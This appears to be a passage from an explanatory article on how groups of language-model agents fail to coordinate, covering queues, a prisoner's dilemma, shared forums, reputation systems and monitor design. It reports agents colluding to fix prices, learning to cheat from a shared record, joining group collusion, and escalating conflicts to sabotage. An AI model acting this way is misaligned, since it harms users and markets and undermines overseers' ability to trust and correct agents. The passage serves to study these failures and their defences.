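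Language-model agents have the most difficulty with tasks that require them to act differently from one another. A queue works only if some wait while others go, and a group trying to reach a target number does better if some members don't adjust. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

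Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to differ more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. But that may not be enough, since groups that combined several models in Maini and colleagues' number game were among the slowest when they knew the size of the error. Anderson worries that a feature of a shared environment could mislead every agent that encounters it. He recommends that the programs monitoring agents use a different model, ideally from a different family, so that they don't make the same mistake.

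### Shared forums and reputation

Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents can agree on common procedures, might prevent some of these failures. In the job queue, for example, agents could agree there to take turns. A forum gives every agent access to information from the whole group, so it goes beyond local learning. If the agents also used it to set and enforce rules, it would be a locally made institution.

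The experiments give only modest support for this idea. The teams that built games had a forum, but those using older models still produced hundreds of conflicting changes. Harmful ideas also spread through a forum as readily as useful ones. The private channel in the pricing game helped sellers fix prices, and agents in Vaid's experiments learned to cheat from the shared record. Vaid's results suggest removing rejected work from view and encouraging agents to post warnings before any cheat has been accepted.

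Reputation could help agents decide whose posts to trust. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, agents using Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while agents using the Sonnet models fell to 62%. With a record of past lies, each agent would not have to identify the liar on its own.

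In the groups of four that had to combine their facts, the agents needed to believe a member who contradicted the majority, so making agents more suspicious of everyone would not solve the problem. Reputations let agents distrust a known liar and still listen to a lone dissenter with a good record.

Reputation works only if an agent loses something when it gets a bad record. A language-model agent may lose nothing, because its operator can copy it, erase its memory or start a new one under another name. A reputation system would therefore need lasting identities and someone to maintain them. But when agents are nearly identical, each record is more informative, because one agent's behaviour helps to predict that of the others.

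Even a well-designed system would have to balance opposing risks. Anderson points out that agents trained to defer to a group are less likely to fight but more likely to join in when the group colludes. Agents trained to resist pressure should be harder to push into bad behavior, but they may follow their own instructions so persistently that a minor conflict escalates to sabotage.
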